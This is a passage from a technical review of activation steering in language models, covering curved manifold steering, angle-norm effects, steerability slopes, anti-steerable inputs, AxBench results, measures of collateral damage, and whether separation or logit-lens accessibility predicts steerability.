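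Shukla reached a similar conclusion in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, using vectors from four existing steering methods. If a steering vector encodes its concept, a sparse autoencoder should break the vector down into features that include the one for that concept. Across 950 concepts and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The test assumes that the autoencoder has a correct feature for each concept, so the autoencoder may be responsible for part of the failure.

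Steering vectors made without optimisation can also violate intensity as scaling, though less dramatically. In the sycophancy result from Panickssery and colleagues, adding and subtracting the contrastive vector both lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer. Researchers could measure how common task-switching is by applying many contrastive vectors at a wide range of strengths and scoring both the intended behaviour and unrelated behaviours at each strength. Without such a test, a steering result at one strength supports a claim about that strength only.

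### Steering along a curve

A long push can also go wrong because a straight line may leave the region where real hidden states lie. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with the days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and collected hidden states from layer 28. They compressed the states to 64 dimensions, averaged those with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The days lie in order around a loop.

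The outputs also form a loop. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and spreads much of the rest over neighbouring days. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the average output distribution for each day, after taking the square root of every probability. The straight-line distance between two distributions in those coordinates is, up to a constant, the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

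They then steered from each day to every other by replacing the hidden state with 50 successive points along a path. The straight path from h₀ to h₁ is

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

with t running from 0 to 1. The curved path, which they call manifold steering, moves the same fraction of the way along the fitted loop. Going from Monday to Thursday on the curve, the probability passes steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path it jumps between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle, words that are not days at all sometimes receive more probability than any single day, an effect visible in the interactive version in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*.

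Simple geometry accounts for much of this. If the loop were a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint between them would lie only 22% of a radius from the centre. A vector there would be roughly the same distance from all seven days. The midpoint between neighbouring days would be 90% of a radius from the centre, so a straight push from one to the next would stay close to the circle. A straight line can therefore be a good approximation for a short move but not for a long one.

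Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by what they call its energy. They measured how far each output distribution p along the path was from the nearest distribution q on the behaviour curve, using −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), and integrated this over the path. Energy is low when the model's outputs stay close to ones it produces without intervention. On average, the straight path had 2.8 times the energy of the curved one.

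### The pullback metric

The curved path comes from the hidden states. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the outputs, by choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for the hidden states that produce it. The theory behind this uses a pullback metric, which defines the length of a step in activation space by how far the step moves the output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

Here J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the output distribution, and g measures distance between distributions. Without the last term, εI, a small step δ would have squared length δᵀJᵀgJδ, the squared distance that Jδ covers in output space. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions and a distribution over weekdays has only a few, so most steps would have zero length. Adding εI, where ε is a small positive number, gives these steps a small positive length.

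The metric differs from the sensitivity of a single state because J varies along the path. A path's length is the integral of its local step lengths, and the best path between two points is the shortest. Ordinary linear steering corresponds to replacing G with the identity matrix, so that a step's length doesn't depend on where it starts or how it changes the output.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the pullback path by numerical optimisation within 32 dimensions. They then measured how closely the pullback path and the straight path each followed the curve fitted to the hidden states, using R², where 1 would be a perfect match.

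| Task | Energy of curved path | Energy of straight path | R² of pullback path | R² of straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search did not use the fitted curve of hidden states, yet its path bent towards that curve in all four tasks. The match is weakest for ages, where even the curved path gives fairly unnatural outputs. For ages, the distance between two values along the activation curve correlates at 0.999 with the distance along the behaviour curve, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance in activation space.

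The method also works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk over the grid, from which it learned the layout. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface moved the model's position on the grid in that direction and barely changed its position along the other axis. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering in a straight line produced frames with a blurred car, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill.

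Both paths start and end at the same two vectors, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" could use Thursday's average directly and ignore the curve. The curve matters for the values in between and when someone cannot choose the endpoint exactly, as is usually the case with h + αv. Fitting the curve also requires knowing the concept's values in advance and having examples of each. This is easy for weekdays and ages, but it is less clear what the intermediate values of honesty or corrigibility would be.

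### Angle and norm

A straight push also changes the length of a hidden state, and length can matter separately from direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split each state x into its norm r, which is its length, and its direction x/r. The concept score c is the cosine of the angle between x and a steering direction s of length 1. Adding αs changes both the norm and the score:

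new norm = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)
new score = (rc + α) / new norm

A state of norm 10 that starts perpendicular to s (c = 0) has a score of 0.71 and a norm of 14.1 after steering with α = 10. With α = 20 they are 0.89 and 22.4, and with α = 40 they are 0.97 and 41.2. The last doubling turns the state only slightly and mostly makes it longer. A perpendicular state of norm 40 would reach a score of only 0.24 at α = 10, so the same α turns different tokens by different amounts. The four strengths in Hewitt's first experiment give four different angles as well as four norms, so later layers could respond differently to each even if they discarded the norm completely.

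Aparin and Gaintseva first tested where concepts are stored by training probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only the direction of the hidden state did almost as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its norm did little better than chance.

They then steered at 75% of each model's depth, at every token, and compared two methods that give a state exactly the same concept score. Spherical steering rotates the state and keeps its norm, while matched addition chooses α separately for each token and lets the norm grow. At high scores, spherical steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than matched addition did. It also reduced accuracy more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, it changed the target behaviour effectively and had the highest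 task score even at a moderate concept score of 0.5.

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of the norm by fixing the angle and multiplying the steered state by a factor β. At a concept score of 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The measures of target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β they tried, from 0.9 to 1.2. For these concepts, the angle therefore determines most of the intended effect, while the norm greatly affects how much damage a strong push does.

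They suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has less room for other information. If a state starts perpendicular to s, adding αs leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Rotating it to a score of 0.7 at constant norm shrinks the rest to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71%, of its original size, and scaling the rotated state by β = 1.2 brings that back to 86%. Many transformers normalise the state before each module, so the next module would receive the same input whether β is 1 or 1.2. But the module's output is added to the unnormalised stream, where it has a larger relative effect if the state is smaller.

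Restoring the norm is not always harmful, however. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same αs to every token, rescaling the results to their original norms made little difference. Turning every token by a fixed angle, which also preserves the norm, raised perplexity much more at high strengths, so how the turning is spread across tokens matters too. All of these comparisons used one layer per model and steering directions built from mean differences. At a concept score of 0.7, perplexity was always lowest at β = 1.2, the largest value tested, so the best scale may be higher.

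## How is steerability measured?

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, turned the slope of behaviour against steering strength into a metric for steerability. It applies to questions with two possible answers, where y⁺ shows the behaviour and y⁻ does not. The model's preference for y⁺ is the difference between the two logits:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

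Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over all the test questions at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the seven averages by least squares. If αᵢ are the strengths, with mean ᾱ, and mᵢ are the average logit differences, with mean m̄, the slope of the line is

s = Σᵢ (αᵢ − ᾱ)(mᵢ − m̄) / Σᵢ (αᵢ − ᾱ)²

Suppose the average logit difference is −1.2 at strength −1, 0.2 at strength 0 and 1.8 at strength 1. The numerator is 3 and the denominator is 2, so the slope is 1.5. Each unit of strength adds about 1.5 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by about 4.5.

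A slope does not show the shape of the response. With three evenly spaced strengths, the average at the middle strength does not affect the slope, so averages of −1.2, −1.2 and 1.8 also give 1.5, even though the behaviour does not change until the strength passes zero. The slope also depends on the length of the steering vector. If the response is linear, doubling the vector doubles the slope, even though the hidden state is no easier to steer. Two methods' slopes are therefore comparable only if their vectors are on the same scale.

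### Inputs that move the wrong way

The slope of the averages equals the average of the slopes for individual prompts. Two prompts with slopes of 4 and −1 therefore give the same score, 1.5, as two prompts with slopes of 1.5 each. In the first pair, steering works very well on one prompt and has the opposite of the intended effect on the other. Tan and colleagues call a prompt with a negative slope anti-steerable.

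Anti-steerable inputs are common. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, mostly about personas and AI-safety behaviours, and in several of them almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used 36 datasets and a slightly different criterion, counting an input as anti-steerable if steering at a strength of 1 lowered m. They found that about a third of all inputs were anti-steerable in Llama 2 7B Chat, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The share depends somewhat on the prompts used to build the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of training prompt and reports overall shares between 29% and 43%. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, as one would expect from a vector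 unrelated to the behaviour.

Some of the variation between inputs comes from the format of the questions. Although Tan and colleagues randomised the letters in their training data, many vectors still worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter. Suppose each unit of steering adds 0.5 to the logit difference by promoting the behaviour, and also adds 1.5 to the logit of "A" relative to "B". The slope is then 2 for prompts where "A" is the desired answer and −1 where it is "B", so half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the vector promotes the behaviour. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

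### Logits, probabilities and written answers

Panickssery and colleagues reported the probability of the desired answer instead of the logit difference, m. When only the two answers count, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so for any single prompt the two measures rise and fall together, but p flattens out near 0 and 1. Adding 1.5 to m raises p from 0.50 to 0.82 if m starts at 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 if m starts at 5. Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference because it is probably closer to linear in the activations.

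When averaged over prompts, the logit difference m and the probability of the desired answer can move in opposite directions. Suppose steering moves one prompt from m = 6 to m = 2 and another from m = −1 to m = 1. The average logit difference falls from 2.5 to 1.5, while the average probability rises from 0.63 to 0.81. The probability better measures how often the model will give the desired answer, and the logit difference better measures how far steering shifted the logits.

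Neither measure accounts for the rest of the vocabulary. If y⁺ has a logit of 2, y⁻ has 0 and an irrelevant token has 10, the logit difference favours y⁺, but the model will produce y⁺ only about once in 3,000 attempts. The probability of y⁺ among all tokens would reveal this, but it still covers only one token, and steering is usually meant to change whole replies.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) applied the slope to 38 datasets and six newer models. They note that multiple-choice results generally correlate with how strongly a behaviour appears in free text. They also note that they did not test fluency, so a vector could score well and still damage the model's writing. Scoring free text is more realistic, but it requires a judge, nearly always another language model, whose errors affect the scores.

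### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse-autoencoder features and had a language model write examples of each. Every method got 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The methods were tested on two tasks, at two layers each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In concept detection, a method has to identify from the hidden states whether a passage contains the concept. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

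A language model judged each steered answer on whether it contained the concept (C), whether it addressed the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F), each with a score of 0, 1 or 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. An answer about the Golden Gate Bridge with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets zero, even though it clearly contains the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

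| Method | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best, with another model writing the instruction to include the concept, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model. Finetuning came next. Among the methods Wu and colleagues class as steering, only their own ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks, came close. They group LoReFT with finetuning, but it also edits hidden states, in a small subspace it learns from examples, and it matched prompting on the 2B model. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence against editing hidden states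 in general than against adding simple vectors to them.

The table also shows that detection can be a poor predictor of steering. A linear probe detects concepts about as well as any other method but is nearly useless as a steering vector. When Wu and colleagues used the training data to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, that feature steered slightly worse than the one with the matching label.

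Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the autoencoder features had scored badly because their labels were wrong. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. With the new labels, steering on the 9B model came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting. Prompting improved too, perhaps because the new labels were simpler, so the gain in steering is not entirely due to better matching. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that were plainly about the concept.

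Steerability scores also depend on which concepts are tested. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from autoencoder features are often very fine-grained, and that the instructions were sampled without regard to the concept being tested. A low score for a concept tied to one odd token is weak evidence of how steerable honesty or refusal is.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a separate implementation of the prompting baseline that scored 1.079 on the 9B model, close to the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues had. But A-PSR, a method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), now beats prompting on the benchmark's overall score. It learns a direction at every layer, together with a gate that sets the strength for each token. Whether A-PSR is a better way to control a model depends on what else it changes.

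### Collateral damage

Perplexity is the most common measure of damage to text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the i-th token. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Researchers use it in two ways. They can measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text, as Aparin and Gaintseva did, or they can let the steered model write and measure how predictable its output is to a model. The latter can be badly misleading. As *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out, a model stuck in a repetitive loop often produces text with low perplexity, while an original idea can have high perplexity because it is rare. That study therefore adds a classifier trained to rate the quality of text.

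Another option is to measure how much steering changes the model on prompts that have nothing to do with the target. If p is the unsteered distribution over next tokens and q the steered one, the KL divergence is

Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

averaged over the unrelated prompts. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of France and the steered model gives it 0.6, with the rest on one wrong answer. The divergence is 0.23. If steering raises "Paris" to 0.95 instead, the divergence is 0.02, although the model has improved. Divergence picks up side effects that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't distinguish harm from harmless change.

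One way to compare methods is to vary the steering strength, plot effect against damage, and compare the effects at equal damage. This works better than dividing effect by damage, because a vector that does almost nothing can have an excellent ratio. For example, a gain of 0.1 at a damage of 0.005 has a ratio of 20, while a gain of 1.3 at a damage of 0.12 has a ratio of about 11.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, did this for 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. They measured effect with a concept score from 0 to 2, and damage as the average loss on eleven tests, including tests of fluency, knowledge, mathematics, jailbreaks and social bias. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 at an average loss of 0.12. Some steering methods had a larger effect than prompting, but all of those also did more damage.

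Some of their results for individual measures, on the 2B model with English instructions, show how much the trade-off can vary. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance to the instruction | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA finetuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
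| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering with the difference of means lowers fluency almost as much as it raises the concept score. Any average over side effects depends on the weights chosen, and Yang and colleagues found that methods ranked differently on different side effects. They also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Damage can therefore be negative, and a ratio between gain and damage is then meaningless.

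Many studies check for damage only with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which can miss damage that appears in long answers. These tests score a single token after an undamaged prompt. In a long answer, each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because of damage to free text.

Few studies directly compare multiple-choice tests with evaluations of written answers, and their results are mixed. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering barely changed accuracy on MMLU and a test of factual recall but made jailbreaks more successful. Standard tests can therefore miss a serious side effect, although this one concerned safety rather than writing quality. In contrast, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026)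 found that MMLU was more sensitive to steering than two other benchmarks, including one in which a judge compared written answers. One method lowered MMLU by 16 points on Llama 3.3 70B because it misclassified neutral text as dishonest and applied a correction. Multiple-choice tests can detect damage to knowledge, but passing them is weak evidence that written answers are intact.

### What a score depends on

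Each of these scores applies to a particular combination of vector, layer, strength, prompt set and model, and changing any one of them can change the score a great deal. In tests by Wu and colleagues on the 2B model, the difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 with the same concepts and hidden states. Testing only the difference of means would have made those states seem much more rigid than they are.

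The choice of strength can matter even more. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate strength for each token, as large as possible without pushing the hidden state out of the region where examples of the target behaviour lie. It also steers only at layers where the vector separates the two classes well. On a spam-classification task with Gemma 2 2B, this method scored 0.88 on an index where higher is better, compared with 0.00 for contrastive activation addition with a fixed strength of 1. On the same task with Llama 3.2 1B, however, the fixed strength did slightly better, scoring 0.61 against 0.56.

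A steering vector also depends on which hidden states it is computed from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. For a vector meant to produce emoji-heavy replies, the source could be a reply full of emojis or just a prompt asking for one. They tested 20 targets on three models, searched over layers and strengths for every source, and counted a reply as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The success rate was 0.198 when they averaged the hidden states over finished replies, and 0.476 when they used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

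Ye and colleagues' explanation is that at the end of the prompt the model is about to produce the behaviour, whereas states from a finished reply partly record what it has already written. Using the state at the last token of a prompt with its answer, which is close to what Panickssery and colleagues did, gave only 0.248. The failure to steer sycophancy with a contrastive vector might therefore be partly due to the token position the vector was taken from.

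Measured steerability also depends on the test prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English instructions to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the gain from the difference of means stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58. Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's instructions. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually still worked, but they transferred less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

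Some datasets get low steerability scores even when the steering vector is built differently. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, and these often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Yet no type was clearly best, and datasets that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. Tan and colleagues found that scores were also similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Certain behaviours may have no single direction in either model, or certain datasets may produce poor vectors in any model. Both studies used only differences of means at one fixed layer per model, so a better method might still succeed.

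A measured score is best read as a lower bound on how steerable a hidden state is, because a better vector may exist. Training a vector directly on the target behaviour, as Hewitt did, may find a better one, but it may also find a direction that ordinary inputs never use. Low scores are good evidence of rigidity only when vectors from several sources fail across a range of layers and strengths, and a trained vector fails too.

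## Can steerability be predicted from the activations?

To find out how steerable a hidden state is, researchers have to search over vectors, layers and steering strengths, scoring many answers at each step. A measure computed from unsteered hidden states could replace much of that search. Some researchers measure how cleanly the states for the two sides of a contrast separate. Others measure how closely the states already point towards the words the model is supposed to produce. Both groups report that their measures correlate highly with steerability, but they explain steering failures differently, and their measures can favour different layers.

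### Measures of separation

A contrastive steering vector μ is the mean of the positive hidden states minus the mean of the negative ones. The signal-to-noise ratio compares its squared length with the spread of the states around their means:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and tr, the trace, adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The discriminability index d′ uses only the position of each state along the line through the two means:

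d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two classes on that line, and s⁺² and s⁻² are the variances.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, μ is (2, 0), and within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio is 4/(1 + 1) = 2, and d′ is 2/√0.5 = 2.83. If the variance of the second coordinate rises to 4.5 in both classes, the ratio falls to 4/(5 + 5) = 0.4, but d′ stays at 2.83 because the extra variation is perpendicular to μ.

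Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between μ and the difference within each contrastive pair. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on which positive state is paired with which negative state. Suppose one question gives the positive state (2, 5) and the negative state (0, 5), and another gives (2, −5) and (0, −5). Both differences are (2, 0), so the mean alignment is 1, the maximum. The signal-to-noise ratio is only 4/(25 + 25) = 0.08, because variation between questions adds to the noise even though it cancels within every pair.

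Manifold capacity is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions at which random projections of the regions spanned by the two classes remain linearly separable with high probability. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions along which the pair differences vary, estimated from the distances between each difference and its two nearest neighbours.

### Separation and steerability on multiple-choice questions

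Bhattarai and Alhanai computed all of these measures except d′ for 38 datasets at the layers of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They built vectors from half of each dataset and measured the slope of behaviour against steering strength on the other half. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, accounting for 58% of the variance.

| Measure | Correlation in individual models | After removing dataset effects | After removing layer effects |
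|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Removing layer effects tests how well the signal-to-noise ratio predicts which behaviours are steerable at a given depth, and its rank correlation with steerability is 0.72. The correlation is 0.56 after removing dataset effects, which tests how well the ratio predicts which layers are good for steering a given behaviour. The ratio does well on both tests, but it is probably better for choosing behaviours than for ranking layers.

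Part of the correlation may come from the length of μ, because a longer μ gives a steeper slope and ‖μ‖² is also the numerator of the ratio. On the persona datasets, the numerator alone correlates with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the full ratio. In the two Llama models, the numerator's linear correlation is close to zero while the ratio still reaches 0.65 and 0.70, so length can't explain all of the correlation. Mean alignment also depends on the length of μ. If all the pair differences have the same length L, their mean alignment is exactly ‖μ‖/L, because differences that point the same way don't cancel when averaged.

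Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what separation detects by building artificial hidden states from known feature directions. One feature, v₀, was stronger on average in the positive class, and a random subset of the others added noise. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between μ and v₀, −0.33 with the number of active noise features, and almost none with how much the features overlapped. They take this as evidence that separation predicts steering because it reflects how well μ recovers the true direction.

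Sampling error alone would produce much of this result. An average over n independent pairs contains noise with a squared length of about (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)/n. If the noise features have the same average in both classes, then

cos²(μ, v₀) ≈ 1 − 1/(n · SNR)

With the 400 pairs in each run, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of 0.71, and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97. More examples would therefore help when the ratio is low, but they don't seem to be enough for all real datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 150 pairs gave a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs for most of 36 datasets. Less steerable datasets needed more pairs before their vectors stabilised, so noise may contribute to poor steering, but many stable vectors also steered badly. Such a vector may be an accurate estimate of the wrong direction, or the behaviour may have no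 single right direction.

The same thesis tested mean alignment and d′ at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. Both predicted larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs (those that move the wrong way). The result for anti-steerable inputs largely avoids the objection about length, since lengthening a vector makes its effect larger but doesn't reverse it, at least while the response is roughly linear. In the datasets that were hard to steer, positive and negative states overlapped heavily along the mean-difference line, which is the direction of the steering vector. Directions found by logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, two standard classifiers, separated the same states with little or no overlap.

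In the thesis, adding instructions or solved examples to the training prompts made the differences align much more closely. With instructions and no answer filled in, ten pairs usually gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from the full set of pairs. These vectors steered no better on average. High alignment therefore seems to be a sign that a behaviour is easy to steer, but raising the alignment for a given behaviour does not necessarily make it easier to steer.

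Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship between the size of the difference in activations between positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered written answers showed the behaviour (correlation −0.045). This is weaker evidence against predicting steerability from activations than it appears, because they steered at only one layer and did not divide the difference by the spread within each class. They also scored the final level of the behaviour rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a trait the model already showed would score well even if steering had no effect.

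### Alignment at the end of the prompt

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on written answers in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, where they used alignment to choose layers. For each of 20 concepts, they wrote 5 pairs of contrasting prompts and combined each pair with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors, taken at the last token of the prompt. With so many vectors of similar length, it is roughly the square of mean alignment, so a mean alignment of 0.7 corresponds to about 0.49.

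They ran an automated search over layers and strengths on three models, with 50 trials per search and a language model judging the answers. Restricting the search to the 15 most aligned layers cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed on average, but it fell noticeably in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. In most of these, alignment at the end of the prompt peaked at a different layer than alignment during the reply. The steering vectors came from the replies. Robertson and colleagues found that such vectors steer better, while Ye and colleagues found the opposite.

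Any rule that excludes bad layers will save trials, so a good comparison would be a fixed block of 15 middle layers. If that block saved as many trials, each concept's alignment profile would add little.

Two concepts with similar alignment can still differ in how hard they are to steer. Robertson and colleagues therefore measure concept granularity, which is the average similarity between differences from the same question divided by the overall average. If the similarity is 0.8 both within questions and overall, the granularity is 1. If the overall similarity drops to 0.4, the granularity is 2, which means the concept's direction changes from question to question. A single vector is then a compromise between directions that each suit only some questions. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (r = −0.46) and longer searches (r = 0.44).

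### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to read intermediate hidden states through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. For prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", Billa records how often the correct answer is the top token under the lens. This share is the linear accuracy, the main part of Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile.

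The profile's two other parts are the probe gap and perturbation sensitivity, λ. The probe gap is the gain in accuracy when a small trained network adds a correction to the hidden state before the lens is applied. A large gap means the answer is present in a form that the output matrix cannot decode directly. λ is the average change in the logits per unit length of a small random perturbation.

Billa uses the two accuracies to distinguish three regimes:

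| Accuracy with the trained correction | Linear accuracy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No steering method works |
| High | Low | A difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | A difference of means works |

In Gemma 2 2B, prompts that continue sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", reach the middle regime very early. The corrected lens gets more than half of the answers right from layer 1, but linear accuracy doesn't pass 10% until layer 19. The prediction for the low–low regime is too strong, because an edit can change an intermediate concept before the model has computed the answer, as Gurnee and colleagues showed by swapping "spider" for "ant".

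To test the predictions, Billa added difference-of-means vectors to prompts with other answers and measured the rise in the target word's probability. The main test used 24 controlled concept families, each with two single-token answers (such as "Europe" and "Asia"), about 22 items per answer, and consistent templates. Across these families, the rank correlation between the highest linear accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in the five models tested. Across families that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.54). Comparing honesty with writing style as steering targets is much more like this second test.

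Even the controlled figures partly reflect concepts for which both numbers are near zero. Among families with linear accuracy above 0.1, the correlation is 0.50 on Pythia 2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 2B, and neither is significant because there are too few families. It remains between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. Billa suggests that the measure works better on larger models, but the correlation is also high on Qwen 1.5B, the smallest of the five.

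Measuring the effect as a change in probability also favours answers that the model is already inclined to give, because probabilities near 0 barely move. Linear accuracy is low too when the model doesn't know the answer. For Gemma 2 2B, linear accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly, and between 0 and 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. A simple measure of how well the model does the task might therefore predict much of the steering effect without using any hidden states.

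Vector length is a problem here too. Billa lists vector lengths for ten concept families on Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 2.4 for "natural" versus "artificial" to 149 for arithmetic. Across these families, steering effect has a rank correlation of 0.68 with vector length and 0.55 with linear accuracy. Ten families chosen to span the range are not enough to establish which predictor is better, but they do show that a concept can look rigid simply because its vector is short.

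### How much of the correlation is depth?

In Gemma 2 2B, linear accuracy is zero up to layer 15 for all five larger concept families that Billa used to compare layers, and it rises sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering effects also grow with depth. Across all layers and families, the rank correlation between linear accuracy and steering effect is 0.78. After removing a linear effect of layer number, the linear correlation is 0.51. For geography it is 0.37, which is not significant. The 0.78 and 0.51 are different kinds of correlation, so the size of the drop is only approximate, but depth clearly accounts for a substantial part of the relationship.

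The true share could be larger, because a straight line poorly describes how these quantities change with depth. Suppose two quantities are both 0 up to layer 17 and both 1 from layer 18 on, for unrelated reasons. Subtracting the same straight line from each leaves two identical curves, so their correlation is still 1. The control in Bhattarai and Alhanai is stricter because it estimates a separate effect for every layer, and the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio barely fell under it.

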